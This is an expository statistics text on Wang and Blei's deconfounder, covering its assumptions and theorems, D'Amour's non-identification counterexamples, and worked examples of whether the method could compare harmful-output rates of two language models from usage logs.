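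*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) disputes that removing the correlations is enough, though an update accepts the claim under two assumptions that Wang and Blei added later. *Multiple Causal Inference with Bayesian Factor Models* (Wang, 2020) gives a tighter version of Wang and Blei's argument. Here, a separator is a variable that makes the causes independent and contains no more information than it needs to do so. Wang assumes that some separator, together with any recorded covariates, satisfies ignorability. Wang also assumes pinpointing, which means that a single function of the observed causes gives the value of every separator. There can then be only one separator, so the one that the factor model finds must be the one that removes the confounding.

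### What the method assumes

Like most causal methods, the deconfounder requires consistency (each cause has only one version) and no interference between units. So one film's cast, for example, must not affect another film's revenue.

The method also assumes that there are no unobserved single-cause confounders, which are variables that affect the outcome and only one of the measured causes. Wang and Blei consider this assumption more plausible when there are many causes. For example, a famous director can attract a circle of capable actors and also makes films that earn more. If several of those actors are in the data, the director's reputation makes their appearances correlated, and the factor model can detect that correlation. If only one of them is, the reputation becomes a single-cause confounder. Wang and Blei demonstrate the problem by deleting variants from simulated genetic data.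 The fewer variants they kept, the closer the deconfounder's error came to that of naive regression.

Overlap must hold given the substitute confounder, meaning that the causes of interest must still vary among units with the same $\hat z$. If two actors always appear together, no method can separate their effects, so Wang and Blei suggest merging them into one cause. Adding hidden variables also tends to weaken overlap, because they explain more of the variation in the causes.

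Pinpointing requires the observed causes to determine the hidden variable exactly. In probabilistic PCA with one hidden variable, the remaining uncertainty about it is

$$\text{Var}(Z_i \mid a_i) = \frac{\lambda^2 \sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2 \sum_j \theta_j^2}$$

If $\lambda$, $\sigma$ and every $\theta_j$ equal 1, the standard deviation of $Z_i$ is 1 before the analyst sees any causes. It falls to 0.58 with two causes, 0.30 with ten and 0.10 with a hundred. It reaches zero only with infinitely many causes, and only if the sum keeps growing. Wang notes that a confounder usually has to affect infinitely many causes to meet the condition. With finite data, pinpointing is approximate and improves as the confounder affects more causes.

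Pinpointing also conflicts with overlap if the analyst wants to change all the causes at once. When $\hat z$ is a function of the causes, fixing $\hat z$ restricts which combinations of causes can occur. For example, if $\hat z$ is a weighted sum of the causes, then $\hat z$ and all but one of the causes determine the last one. The linear outcome model has the same problem with probabilistic PCA because $\hat z$ is an exact linear function of $a$, so many pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fit the data equally well. A penalty on large coefficients will select one pair, but that choice comes from the penalty, not the data.

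Some combinations of models avoid this problem. The *Supplementary Material* to Wang and Blei's article gives an example with Gaussian noise throughout, in which two causes depend on a hidden confounder and its square, and the outcome is linear in the causes and the confounder. The squared term makes the confounder's contribution non-Gaussian, and the joint distribution of the causes and the outcome then determines the two effects. This reasoning fails if the factor model is also linear.

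### What the three theorems deliver

Wang and Blei prove three identification results, numbered 6 to 8. All assume pinpointing, no unobserved single-cause confounder, and the usual conditions on interference and versions. They differ in which effect they identify and how they avoid the conflict with overlap. The formulas below omit recorded covariates, which the analyst can add to $Z$.

Theorem 6 is about changing every cause at once, as in replacing the whole cast:

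$$E[Y(a)] - E[Y(a')] = E_Z\big[E[Y \mid A = a, Z]\big] - E_Z\big[E[Y \mid A = a', Z]\big]$$

It needs two further conditions. First, the substitute confounder must be a step function of the causes, which means it is constant within regions and jumps between them. This can happen when the causes are continuous and the hidden variable is a category. Second, the outcome must be a smooth function of the causes plus a separate function of the confounder, with no interaction between them. Within a region the confounder is constant, so any change in the expected outcome comes from the causes. Since there is no interaction, the analyst can add up these changes across regions to compare any $a$ with any $a'$. Wang and Blei think the second condition often holds in genetics, where a variant's effect on a trait may not depend on ancestry.

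Theorem 7 covers a change to only the first $k$ causes, such as adding two particular actors to films while the rest of the cast varies as it normally does:

$$E\big[Y(a_{1:k}, A_{k+1:m})\big] - E\big[Y(a'_{1:k}, A_{k+1:m})\big]$$
$$= E_Z\big[E[Y \mid A_{1:k} = a_{1:k}, Z]\big] - E_Z\big[E[Y \mid A_{1:k} = a'_{1:k}, Z]\big]$$

Here the extra condition is overlap for those $k$ causes. This overlap is compatible with pinpointing because the other causes can still determine $Z$. The causes and the confounder can combine in any way to produce the outcome. To apply the theorem, the analyst uses the subset deconfounder, which regresses the outcome on the $k$ causes and the substitute confounder and leaves out the other causes. If the choice of language model can count as one of the causes, comparing two models means changing one cause, so Theorem 7 is the closest match to the evaluator's problem.

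Theorem 8 identifies what would have happened to units that had causes $a$ if they had instead had causes $a'$:

$$E[Y(a') \mid A = a] = E_Z\big[E[Y \mid A = a', Z]\big]$$

The theorem doesn't need overlap, but it applies only when $a$ and $a'$ lead to the same substitute confounder. (The 2019 text prints $a$ instead of $a'$ on the right-hand side, but the proof and Wang's dissertation have $a'$.) If the substitute captures genre, the producer can use the theorem to estimate what a James Bond film would have earned with the cast of the Bourne films, since both are spy films, but not with the cast of *The Shawshank Redemption*, which isn't one.

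None of the three theorems gives the average outcome $E[Y(a)]$ on its own. Wang and Blei say so when they explain why their results are consistent with Alexander D'Amour's proof that this average is not identified in general.

### The authors' own tests

Wang and Blei first demonstrated the method on simulated genetic data with 5,000 people and 100,000 variants. They generated heights from a linear model with hidden confounders, so they knew the true effect of every variant. Naive regression had a root-mean-square error of 0.496. Adding reconstructed causes from a Poisson factorisation with 50 hidden variables reduced the error by 17%, to 0.412. The corresponding figure in Wang's dissertation is 0.416, for a slightly different outcome model.

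The adjustment reduces the error, but the error is large with or without it. If the effects were generated as in Wang and Blei's main simulations, 99% of them were zero and the rest had a standard deviation of 0.5. Guessing zero for every variant would then give an error of about 5 in the same units. The result is better evidence that the adjustment moves estimates in the right direction than that the estimates are accurate.

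The main simulations compare several factor models, on both continuous and yes-or-no traits. These are the results for one way of simulating ancestry, again in units of 0.01:

| Adjustment | Predictive score | Error, continuous trait | Error, yes-or-no trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive regression) | – | 49.66 | 39.39 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.01 | 47.33 | 40.24 |
| Probabilistic PCA | 0.13 | 46.05 | 36.01 |
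| Poisson factorisation | 0.15 | 44.58 | 36.30 |
| Deep exponential family | 0.18 | 41.05 | 33.88 |
| The true confounder | – | 40.27 | 31.09 |

For the continuous trait, the deep exponential family closed 92% of the gap between naive regression and adjusting for the true confounder, while probabilistic PCA closed 38%. For the yes-or-no trait, which is closer to a harmful-or-not label, the figures were 66% and 41%. The mixture model failed its check and did worse on that trait than no adjustment. In a noisier version of the same simulation, adjusting for the true confounder barely changed the error (from 6.55 to 6.54), so that version is a weak test of the method.

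In a smaller study, the deconfounder at best removed about half of the squared bias, but it increased the variance. Wang and Blei took real data on marital status and smoking exposure for 9,708 people, simulated their medical expenses, and hid the age at which each person last smoked. A linear factor model scored 0.03 on the predictive check and gave no improvement. A quadratic one scored 0.12, and its best version cut the squared bias from 24.19 to 11.55 while raising the variance from 0.28 to 5.95. Total error fell from 24.48 to 17.51, compared with 5.14 when the hidden age was available.

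Nobody knows the true effects for real films, so Wang and Blei tested predictions instead. They reasoned that a causal model should predict better than a purely predictive one when the mix of films changes. On held-out films in languages other than English, the average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −2.5 for naive regression, −2.1 with recorded covariates and about −1.5 with the deconfounder. On a random sample of films, the deconfounder did slightly worse than naive regression (−1.2 against −1.1). This evidence is indirect, since a model can predict unusual films better for reasons unrelated to confounding. The individual corrections are plausible, though. The casts of the *X-Men* and *Avengers* films were among those whose estimated contribution fell most, and being part of a series both brings back the same actors and affects revenue.

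### Causes that affect one another

Causes can be correlated because one influences another, but the independence argument assumes that every correlation comes from a shared source. Wang and Blei give the example $A_2 = A_1 + \varepsilon$, with random noise $\varepsilon$. To make these two causes independent, $Z$ would have to equal one of them. That cause would then be fixed at any given value of $Z$, so overlap would fail. Some forms of influence avoid this problem. If $A_2 = |A_1| + \varepsilon$, then $Z = |A_1|$ works, because the sign of $A_1$ can still vary.

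An analyst may not notice the problem. Wang and Blei repeated the smoking study with a third cause that depended on marital status. No valid substitute confounder exists there, yet the linear and quadratic factor models passed the predictive check with scores of 0.28 and 0.20, higher than the 0.12 in the original study. The deconfounder still reduced the bias, but it increased the variance so much that the best total error was 41.80, compared with 41.90 without adjustment.

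Wang and Blei's advice about causes that affect one another became firmer over time. In the 2019 paper, they wrote that the method can still give unbiased estimates in this case, but recommended using it where causes do not affect one another. In a reply to critics that October, they specifically advised against using it on time series. In a dissertation, Wang gave "no" as the short answer to whether the method can recover average total effects when causes affect one another. These effects include the part of a cause's effect that passes through other causes. Wang added that, with further assumptions, the method may still recover each cause's direct effect.

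## Fitting models and prompt features into the method

The deconfounder needs many causes, but an evaluator comparing model A with model B has only one cause of interest, the model that answered the prompt. The evaluator must therefore decide what counts as a unit and find other variables to serve as causes. No published study appears to have done this to compare language models. Four sets of causes seem possible: an indicator for each model; the choice of model together with prompt features; prompt features alone, for a single model's harmful outputs; and attributes of models, with each model as a unit. These set-ups estimate different effects, and only some of them concern the effect of the model.

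### One indicator per model

Suppose a log covers $m$ models, and let $A_j$ be 1 if model $j$ answered a given prompt and 0 otherwise. This resembles the film data, with models in place of actors. But a film has many actors, while each prompt in the log has exactly one answering model:

$$A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_m = 1$$

The indicators are therefore correlated regardless of why users chose. In the two-model log, the correlation is exactly −1, and it would be even if users had chosen at random.

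The deconfounder needs a factor $Z$ that makes the indicators independent. The variance of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their variances, and this sum never varies. Writing $p_j(z)$ for the probability that model $j$ answers when $Z = z$, this gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^m p_j(z)\,\big(1 - p_j(z)\big) = 0$$

No term can be negative, so every $p_j(z)$ must be 0 or 1. Any factor that removes the correlation therefore determines which model answered. No two models share a value of the factor, so overlap fails completely, however many models and prompts the log contains.

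The indicators also carry no information about difficulty, because their joint distribution consists only of each model's share of the prompts. Wang and Blei advise merging two causes when one determines the other. Here that leaves a single cause, and they point out that a single cause cannot provide evidence of dependence.

The indicators could vary more freely if the unit were a user, since one person may use several models in a month. The outcome might then be the number of harmful outputs the person received. But giving someone an extra model may also lead them to send more prompts, so the effect being measured would no longer be the model's effect on a fixed population of prompts. Heavy users would also tend to try more models and receive more harmful outputs, so the main factor would probably be how much people use the models.

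### Model choice among the prompt features

An evaluator can instead treat the choice of model and the recorded prompt features as causes. These features might include length, language, topic label, persona (who the user claims to be) and stated purpose. Each unit is a prompt, and the outcome is whether the response was harmful. The evaluator fits a factor model to all these causes, then applies the subset deconfounder with the choice of model as the cause of interest. If the assumptions hold, this estimates $\tau$.

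In the most favourable version of the example, riskiness is the only thing that connects these variables. Suppose a feature such as a fictional purpose appears in 60% of risky prompts and 20% of ordinary ones. Half of A's prompts and a tenth of B's are risky, so the feature appears in 40% of A's prompts and 24% of B's. If several other features are also more common in risky prompts, all these features will be correlated with one another and with the choice of model. A factor model with one hidden yes-or-no variable would fit all these correlations, and that variable would be riskiness.

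Even then, a short list of features causes trouble. With five such features, Bayes' rule gives these values for the substitute confounder, which is the estimated chance that a prompt is risky:

| Features present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A answered | 3% | 16% | 53% | 87% | 98% | 99.6% |
| B answered | 0.3% | 2% | 11% | 43% | 82% | 96% |

The rows differ because the choice of model is evidence of risk. No value of the substitute confounder appears in both rows, so the log can't be used to compare A with B at the same value. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the harmful-output rate changes smoothly between values, for example between 82% and 87%. Adding more features of this kind pushes most prompts towards 0% or 100% in both rows, as pinpointing requires.

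The evaluator could also solve this problem by leaving the choice of model out of the factor model. A prompt with three of the five features would then get a value of 74% whichever model answered it. But the evaluator would be using the features as proxies, which is a different method with its own assumptions.

#### Features that come from the same text

Real prompt features are often correlated for reasons unrelated to risk. A prompt's word count almost determines its number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, so an evaluator should keep only one of the two. Length also affects features that look unrelated to it. A keyword that occurs on average once every 500 words will appear in about 4% of 20-word prompts and 55% of 400-word prompts. Two such keywords will be correlated across a log of short and long prompts even if their subjects are unrelated. A factor model with only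 one or two hidden variables may then fit best when those variables describe length rather than riskiness.

Features can also influence one another. Questions about medication tend to contain the word "dose", and people who say they are nurses tend to state a clinical purpose. Wang and Blei warn that a valid substitute confounder may not exist when causes are related like this. However, the evaluator wants only the model's effect, and Theorem 7 requires overlap only for the cause of interest. The factor can therefore include the topic, as long as both models answer prompts on that topic.

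It is more serious if a feature influences the choice of model. A router may send long prompts to B, or speakers of one language may prefer A. Since the log contains these features, the evaluator can adjust for them directly as known confounders, alongside the substitute. Wang and Blei generally recommend conditioning on known confounders, especially if they might be single-cause confounders, but caution that this makes the estimates less precise.

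People may also choose a model first and then write their prompts to suit it. If users tell one another that A accepts requests framed as fiction, that framing will become more common in prompts sent to A. A factor that explains this correlation has to vary with either the fiction label or the choice of model. If it varies with the choice of model, overlap fails for the same reason as with one indicator per model.

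Some combinations of features never occur, such as a child persona with a professional purpose. This prevents an evaluator from separating the effects of those two features, but it doesn't harm the comparison between models. A missing combination of model and feature does, as when B doesn't support a language.

#### Labels from one annotator

Software can measure length and detect language, but topic, persona and purpose usually require someone to read the prompt, and that reader is often another language model. If the same model assigns all three labels, its misreadings can make them correlated. Suppose two labels each truly apply to 10% of prompts, independently of each other, and the annotator misreads 5% of prompts and assigns both labels to them. Both labels will then appear on 6.0% of prompts, compared with 2.1% if the assigned labels were independent. A factor model would pick up the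 annotator's errors, even if they have nothing to do with which model answered or whether the response was harmful.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which several language models score the same outputs and their scores share errors because the models have similar biases, for example about length or style. The method separates a factor for true quality from the factors behind the shared errors, and it reduced error by up to 26.8% in tests on 12 public benchmarks. The correlations alone are not enough to identify the quality factor, so Zhao and colleagues assume by default that it is the strongest one. They suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when this is doubtful.

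The strongest factor among prompt labels could reflect the prompt's risk, its length or the annotator's habits. The deconfounder adjusts for every factor it finds, so the evaluator doesn't need to know what each one represents. But an irrelevant factor makes the estimate noisier, and it can take the place of the relevant one if the factor model allows only a few factors.

#### Confounders that leave no trace in the features

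A confounder that affects both the choice of model and the harm, but none of the recorded features, is a single-cause confounder. Usage logs offer several plausible examples:

- B refuses a request, so the user pastes it into A. A's prompts then include extra requests that were risky enough for B to refuse, with the same length, language and topic label as many harmless ones.
- Users share a jailbreak, a piece of wording designed to get round safeguards, that works on one model. People who know it choose that model, and a short phrase may not change any recorded feature.
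- Software developers who prefer A also set it to generate more random responses, and the log omits this setting.
- Users judge the outputs themselves, and stricter users prefer one model, which is the kind of case that Jin and Syrgkanis study.

Single-cause confounders are less likely when there are many causes of one kind, such as actors, and Wang and Blei suggest the same may hold for the words in a text. In a usage log, however, a user or a router chooses the model, while the features are properties of the prompt. Adding a hundred features helps only if a confounder that affects the choice of model also influences what the user writes. Otherwise, the factor model can miss that confounder even if it fits the data perfectly.

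The following table applies the assumptions to this set-up, with the signs of trouble that an evaluator could look for.

| Assumption | Status with prompt features | Visible symptom if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each model has one version | Holds if the log records versions, settings and filters | A model's rate jumps on a date when its prompts did not change |
| No feature determines another | Often fails for features of one text | Near-perfect correlations; the main factor follows length |
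| Causes do not affect one another | Fails when topic shapes wording or a feature drives routing | Certain pairs stay correlated after fitting the factor |
| Shared labelling errors do not dominate the factor | Doubtful with a single annotator | Correlations shrink when different annotators assign different labels |
| Both models occur at each value of the factor | Depends on users and routing rules | Few or no prompts for one model in some range |
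| The causes pinpoint the confounder | Approximate at best; better with more features related to risk | The substitute is uncertain, and depends on which model answered |
| No single-cause confounder | Often implausible | None |

The predictive check may also miss a poor fit for the one cause that matters, the choice of language model. With 30 prompt features, that column makes up only about 3% of the held-out values, so a factor model could predict it badly and still get a good overall score. The evaluator should therefore check that column separately.

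### Prompt features as causes for one model at a time

The evaluator could also study one model at a time, with only the prompt features as causes. This would estimate how much a nurse persona, for example, raises A's harmful-output rate. The estimate could help a developer decide which kinds of prompts to work on, but it would not show whether A is more harmful than B.

In the example, risk raises A's rate by 19 points, from 1% to 20%, and B's by 28 points. If A's rates were 10% and 29%, risk would still add 19 points, but A would then be more harmful than B on the common mix of prompts (15.7% against 10.4%). Comparing the models requires their overall rates, which the deconfounder's theorems do not provide.

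The closest published application has this structure. *Causal Value Attribution of Marketing Labels in LLM-Generated Ads* (You, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) analysed 29,177 make-up advertisements. Marketers chose labels such as "long-wear" or "beauty enthusiast", a language model wrote the text from them, and the outcome was user engagement, such as likes and comments. The labels are the causes, and which labels occur together gives information about shared confounders such as the campaign's budget.

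You and colleagues allow for single-cause confounders. For example, a cartoon character's brief popularity might lead marketers to choose one label and also increase engagement, without affecting any other label. Such a confounder can't be detected from the correlations among labels, so they calculate a bound on the bias it could cause. In a field experiment, the label combinations that their system recommended got 32.7% more engagement than the control combinations. This is good evidence for the recommendations but weaker evidence for the deconfounder, because the system also used the advertisements' text and images, along with recorded details of the campaigns. Marketers also choose their labels directly, whereas many prompt features are measured from text that someone has already written.

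#### Editing the features instead

An evaluator who can run the model rarely needs a hidden factor to study prompt features. They can run a stored prompt with and without an added persona and compare the responses. The rest of the request stays the same, so its original difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

The edit still changes more than the persona. Adding "I am a nurse" lengthens the prompt and may change its tone, and any change of wording can alter a language model's response. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the intended change with incidental ones. They propose comparing it with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens but keeps the meaning.

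Their first experiment used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They swapped the gender in each question and counted how often the model's answer changed. As a control, another language model paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence per question. They tested two models derived from DeepSeek-R1:

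| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

For the smaller model, this is a difference of about seven answers out of 919. Without the control, an evaluator might have attributed all 137 changed answers to gender. The abstract mentions only the smaller model, but the gender swap had a detectable effect on the larger one. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave each answer, found the same pattern (p = 0.285 for the smaller model and 0.016 for the larger). The evidence for the larger model is modest, since these p-values are not corrected for testing two models with two measures.

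The paraphrase has to change as much of the prompt as the edit does. On one medical triage question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% of the tokens changed 14%. Running the original prompt several times is not a sufficient control either. Yang and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of medical triage, testing 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than the model's ordinary randomness, but in 12 of those 14, its effect was not significantly different from that of a paraphrase.

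Those 24 combinations, each tested on five measures, gave 120 tests. Five were significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, all with the smaller model and an edit that made the language more colourful. With only 100 patient descriptions per test, the study could easily have missed small effects. The method does find large ones. When the models were asked whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's.

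An evaluator of harmful outputs would have to adapt this design. The most sensitive measures require probabilities for a fixed set of answers, which a free-text response doesn't have. Counting changed labels is less useful than comparing harmful-output rates, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the rate. Suppose a nurse persona raises A's rate on risky prompts from 20% to 26%, and a matched paraphrase raises it to 23%. The evaluator should attribute only three of those six points to the persona. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that three-point difference would be about 1.9 points before any gain from pairing, so a convincing result might take several thousand prompts.

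Small effects can also disappear when the outcome has only two possible values. Yang and colleagues asked models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. For one model, making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a statistically very clear effect. Yet the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher after swapping the gender than after paraphrasing, because the model was already very confident about most biographies.

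### Attributes of models as causes

In the remaining set-up, each unit is a model and the causes are its attributes, such as its size, its base model and how its developer tuned it. The outcome is the model's harmful-output rate, which can be measured in a crossed evaluation so that prompt difficulty is not a confounder. The confounding comes instead from differences between models.

This is closer to the film data than any arrangement of a usage log. A developer who cares about safety may filter the training data, tune the model to refuse harmful requests and pay for red-teaming. If the data include all three attributes, the developer's priorities will make them correlated, just as a director's reputation makes the casting of different actors correlated.

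The base model is another likely confounder, because developers often create new models by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Suppose safety tuning lowers the harmful-output rate by 5 points in models built from either of two base models, X and Y. Without the tuning, the rate is 30% for models built from X and 10% for those built from Y. Equal numbers of models are built from X and Y, but developers have safety-tuned 80% of those built from X and 20% of those built from Y. The tuned models then average 21% and the others 14%, so the tuning appears to raise the rate by 7 points. Comparing models within each base gives the correct effect, a 5-point reduction.

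Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, show on real data that the base model matters. They used the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and identified the base model for 3,360 of them. Three principal components explained about 97% of the variation in scores across the leaderboard. When they repeated the analysis separately for the eight most common base models, only five gave nearly the same components. A factor model fitted to all the models together can therefore hide differences between base-model families.

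Jin and colleagues then looked for causal relations among the hidden capabilities and found a pattern in which general ability affects instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematics. They limit this conclusion to four base models. As a partial test, they fine-tuned models on an instruction-following benchmark. Llama-3-8B's score on that benchmark rose from 0.12 to 0.50, but its mathematics score stayed at 0.05. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score rose from 0.23 to 0.28, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.29 to 0.32. These results offer some support for the link from instruction-following to mathematics in the Qwen models, but not in Llama-3-8B.

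Jin and colleagues identified the base model as a common cause from the leaderboard's records, and they control for it by analysing each family separately. They infer the hidden capabilities from benchmark scores, which are outcomes, not causes. For both reasons, their method is not a deconfounder. An evaluator who extracted a factor from harmful-output scores, which are also outcomes, and adjusted for it could remove part of the effect of interest. Jin and colleagues leave standard tools for estimating effects from these data, such as matching similar models, to future work.

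A factor inferred from scores may also be something the evaluator could have looked up. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that standard factor models of benchmark results often produce a dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. He includes size in his model as a recorded variable, which removes that factor and improves the fit. Recording the size and base model directly is safer than relying on a factor to recover them.

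Recording the base model creates a new problem with overlap, because it fixes several other attributes. Every model fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion parameters, so comparisons within that family can't show the effect of size. Comparisons between families can, but the amount of evidence they provide depends on the number of base models, not on the thousands of models derived from them. The evidence is much better for attributes that vary within a family, such as the type of fine-tuning.

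A and B may differ in size, training data, tuning and many details that their developers have never published, so even a good estimate of the effect of fine-tuning would not answer the original question about them. Adding up the effects of the known attributes would give the difference between the two models only if the list were complete and the effects did not interact. A company choosing between A and B doesn't need to separate these attributes, because it will get all of them with whichever model it chooses.

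## Whether the hidden factor fixes the effect on a yes-or-no outcome

Suppose the choice of model and the prompt features are independent among prompts of equal risk, and no unrecorded confounder affects the choice of model alone. Suppose also that a factor model has correctly recovered how risk is distributed. The evaluator then knows how common risky prompts are and what share of each model's prompts were risky, but still can't tell from the log how the harmful outputs were divided between risky and ordinary prompts. The factor model can't provide this information because the evaluator fits it without using the outcome.

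D'Amour (2019) showed in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* that this gap usually leaves the effect unidentified. The paper gives two counterexamples, one linear and one with only yes-or-no variables, and then a general proof.

### A linear model with a free scale

In the linear counterexample, a hidden factor $U$ influences several causes and the outcome:

$$A_j = \alpha_j U + \varepsilon_j, \qquad Y = \sum_j \beta_j A_j + \gamma U + \varepsilon_Y$$

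All the noise is Gaussian, and the analyst wants the effects $\beta_j$. The correlations among the causes depend on the products $\alpha_j \alpha_k \sigma_U^2$, where $\sigma_U^2$ is the variance of the factor. Doubling every $\alpha_j$ and halving the factor's standard deviation leaves these products unchanged, so the causes contain no information about the factor's scale.

Analysts usually set $\sigma_U^2 = 1$, which is harmless if they only want to describe the causes. Here it just moves the uncertainty to $\gamma$, the factor's effect on the outcome. For a wide range of values of $\gamma$, some set of effects fits the data perfectly:

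$$\beta = b - \gamma\,\Sigma^{-1}\alpha$$

where $b$ contains the coefficients from naive regression and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the causes. The only limit on $\gamma$ is that the factor can't account for more variation in the outcome than there is.

Suppose there are three causes, each with $\alpha_j = 1$, noise of variance 1 and a true effect of 0.2. The true $\gamma$ is 2, and the outcome's noise has variance 3. Naive regression estimates each effect as 0.7. Any $\gamma$ between −4 and 4 fits the data equally well, so the effect of each cause could be anything from −0.3 to 1.7. Unlimited data would make the estimate of 0.7 exact but wouldn't narrow this range. D'Amour calls the set of answers that fit equally well an ignorance region. In D'Amour's numerical example, this region includes effects with the wrong sign and effects nearly twice as large as the true ones.

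Adding causes doesn't necessarily help. D'Amour lets the number of causes grow while each becomes more weakly tied to the factor, and the region stays the same size relative to the true effects. Because the ties weaken, the causes never determine the factor exactly, so this version doesn't test the case on which Wang and Blei rely. If the example above had 100 causes, each tied to the factor as strongly as those three, the range for each effect would narrow to 0.05 to 0.39. But the errors would all go in the same direction, so the estimated effect of raising every cause by one unit could be anywhere from about 5 to 39, when the true effect is 20.

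### The free cell in the two-by-two table

D'Amour's other counterexample is closer to the evaluator's problem because the factor, the causes and the outcome are all yes-or-no variables. A yes-or-no factor has no scale to determine. If at least three causes depend on it and are otherwise independent, the factor model is unique, except for which of the two groups is called "risky". The evaluator can then calculate how common risky prompts are overall and among prompts with any given causes.

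Take all the prompts with one particular set of causes. Let $r$ be the share that are risky, $h$ the share that drew a harmful output, and $x$ the share that did both. The four possibilities form a table:

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $x$ | $r - x$ | $r$ |
| Ordinary | $h - x$ | $1 - r - h + x$ | $1 - r$ |
| Total | $h$ | $1 - h$ | 1 |

The factor model gives the row totals and the log gives the column totals. These leave one cell free, because any value of $x$ fixes the other three cells. The only restriction is that no cell can be negative:

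$$\max(0,\ r + h - 1) \le x \le \min(r, h)$$

The harmful-output rate on risky prompts is $x/r$, and on ordinary prompts it is $(h-x)/(1-r)$. If a share $\pi$ of the whole population is risky, the adjusted rate is

$$\pi\,\frac{x}{r} + (1-\pi)\,\frac{h-x}{1-r}$$

This changes with $x$ unless $r = \pi$, in which case the prompts already have the population's mix and the raw rate $h$ is correct. D'Amour gives an example with six causes and a factor present in 30% of cases. When three of the six causes are present, the chance of the factor is still 30% and the region is a single point. When any other number of causes is present, the region is a range.

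D'Amour's theorem extends this beyond yes-or-no variables. If the factor model is known exactly and the analyst doesn't restrict how the outcome depends on the causes and the factor, then either there is no confounding or the effects are not identified. This is because the data are always consistent with the factor being unrelated to the outcome among units with the same causes. In the table, that case is $x = rh$, where the adjusted rate equals the raw one. If the true $x$ is different, at least two adjusted rates fit the data.

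### The ranges for models A and B

In the running example, suppose the factor model has correctly shown that 30% of all prompts are risky, along with 50% of A's and 10% of B's. The features are independent of the choice of model among prompts of equal risk, so the evaluator can use one table for each model. A answered 10,000 prompts, of which 5,000 were risky, and produced 1,050 harmful outputs. If $X$ of these were on risky prompts, A's table is:

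| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $X$ | $5{,}000 - X$ | 5,000 |
| Ordinary | $1{,}050 - X$ | $3{,}950 + X$ | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,050 | 8,950 | 10,000 |

$X$ can be anything from 0 to 1,050. A's rate on the common mix of prompts is

$$0.3 \times \frac{X}{5{,}000} + 0.7 \times \frac{1{,}050 - X}{5{,}000}$$

which runs from 14.7% when $X = 0$ down to 6.3% when $X = 1{,}050$. For B, with 1,000 risky prompts, 9,000 ordinary ones and 480 harmful outputs, the rate is

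$$0.3 \times \frac{X}{1{,}000} + 0.7 \times \frac{480 - X}{9{,}000}$$

which rises from 3.7% when $X = 0$ to 14.4% when $X = 480$.

| | Harmful outputs on risky prompts | Rate on risky prompts | Rate on ordinary prompts | Rate on the common mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lowest | 1,050 | 21% | 0% | 6.3% |
| A, truth | 1,000 | 20% | 1% | 6.7% |
| A, risk makes no difference | 525 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
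| A, highest | 0 | 0% | 21% | 14.7% |
| B, lowest | 0 | 0% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| B, risk makes no difference | 48 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| B, truth | 300 | 30% | 2% | 10.4% |
| B, highest | 480 | 48% | 0% | 14.4% |

The true rates of 6.7% and 10.4% lie inside the ranges, but so do the raw rates. The language model's effect could be anything from −8.1 to +11.0 points, so the evaluator can't tell which model is more harmful. The factor model still narrows the range for the effect from 100 points wide to 19, because without it, each language model's rate on the prompts it never answered could be anything from 0% to 100%.

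Some of these possibilities are far-fetched, such as A never failing on a risky prompt but failing on 21% of ordinary ones. An evaluator can narrow the ranges by ruling out such cases, but this requires outside judgement about harm, because the factor model describes only the causes. Splitting the tables by prompt features can also narrow the ranges, but each smaller table has its own free cell unless its features determine whether the prompts are risky.

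Statistical software will still return a single estimate. D'Amour simulated 15,000 data points from the six-cause example and estimated one of the adjusted rates by maximum likelihood, with a weak penalty that pulled the relation between factor and outcome towards a chosen value. Analysts often add such penalties to stabilise a fit. If the effect were identified, a weak penalty should hardly matter with this much data, but here it determined where in the ignorance region the estimate fell.

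### When the features settle the risk

Collecting enough features to leave no doubt about which prompts are risky removes the free cell, but it makes overlap fail if the evaluator wants to set all the causes at once.

Take a combination of causes with an observed harmful-output rate of 5%, where the features all but rule out that a prompt is risky. If one prompt in 100,000 is risky, those few prompts could all have drawn harmful outputs, or none of them, with almost no change to the 5%. The log therefore contains practically no information about risky prompts with these causes. But risky prompts make up 30% of the population, so the adjusted rate could be anything from

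$$0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 0\% = 3.5\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 100\% = 33.5\%$$

If a combination of causes makes risk almost certain, the range would be 70 points wide, because the log would lack evidence about ordinary prompts. As the number of causes grows, nearly every prompt falls into one of these two situations.

D'Amour (2019), in *Comment*, traces both problems to the analyst using the causes as measurements of the confounder and also as the treatments whose effects are to be estimated. Imperfect measurement leaves the relation between the confounder and the outcome undetermined, but if the causes measure the confounder perfectly, the analyst never sees the same causes with a different value of the confounder.

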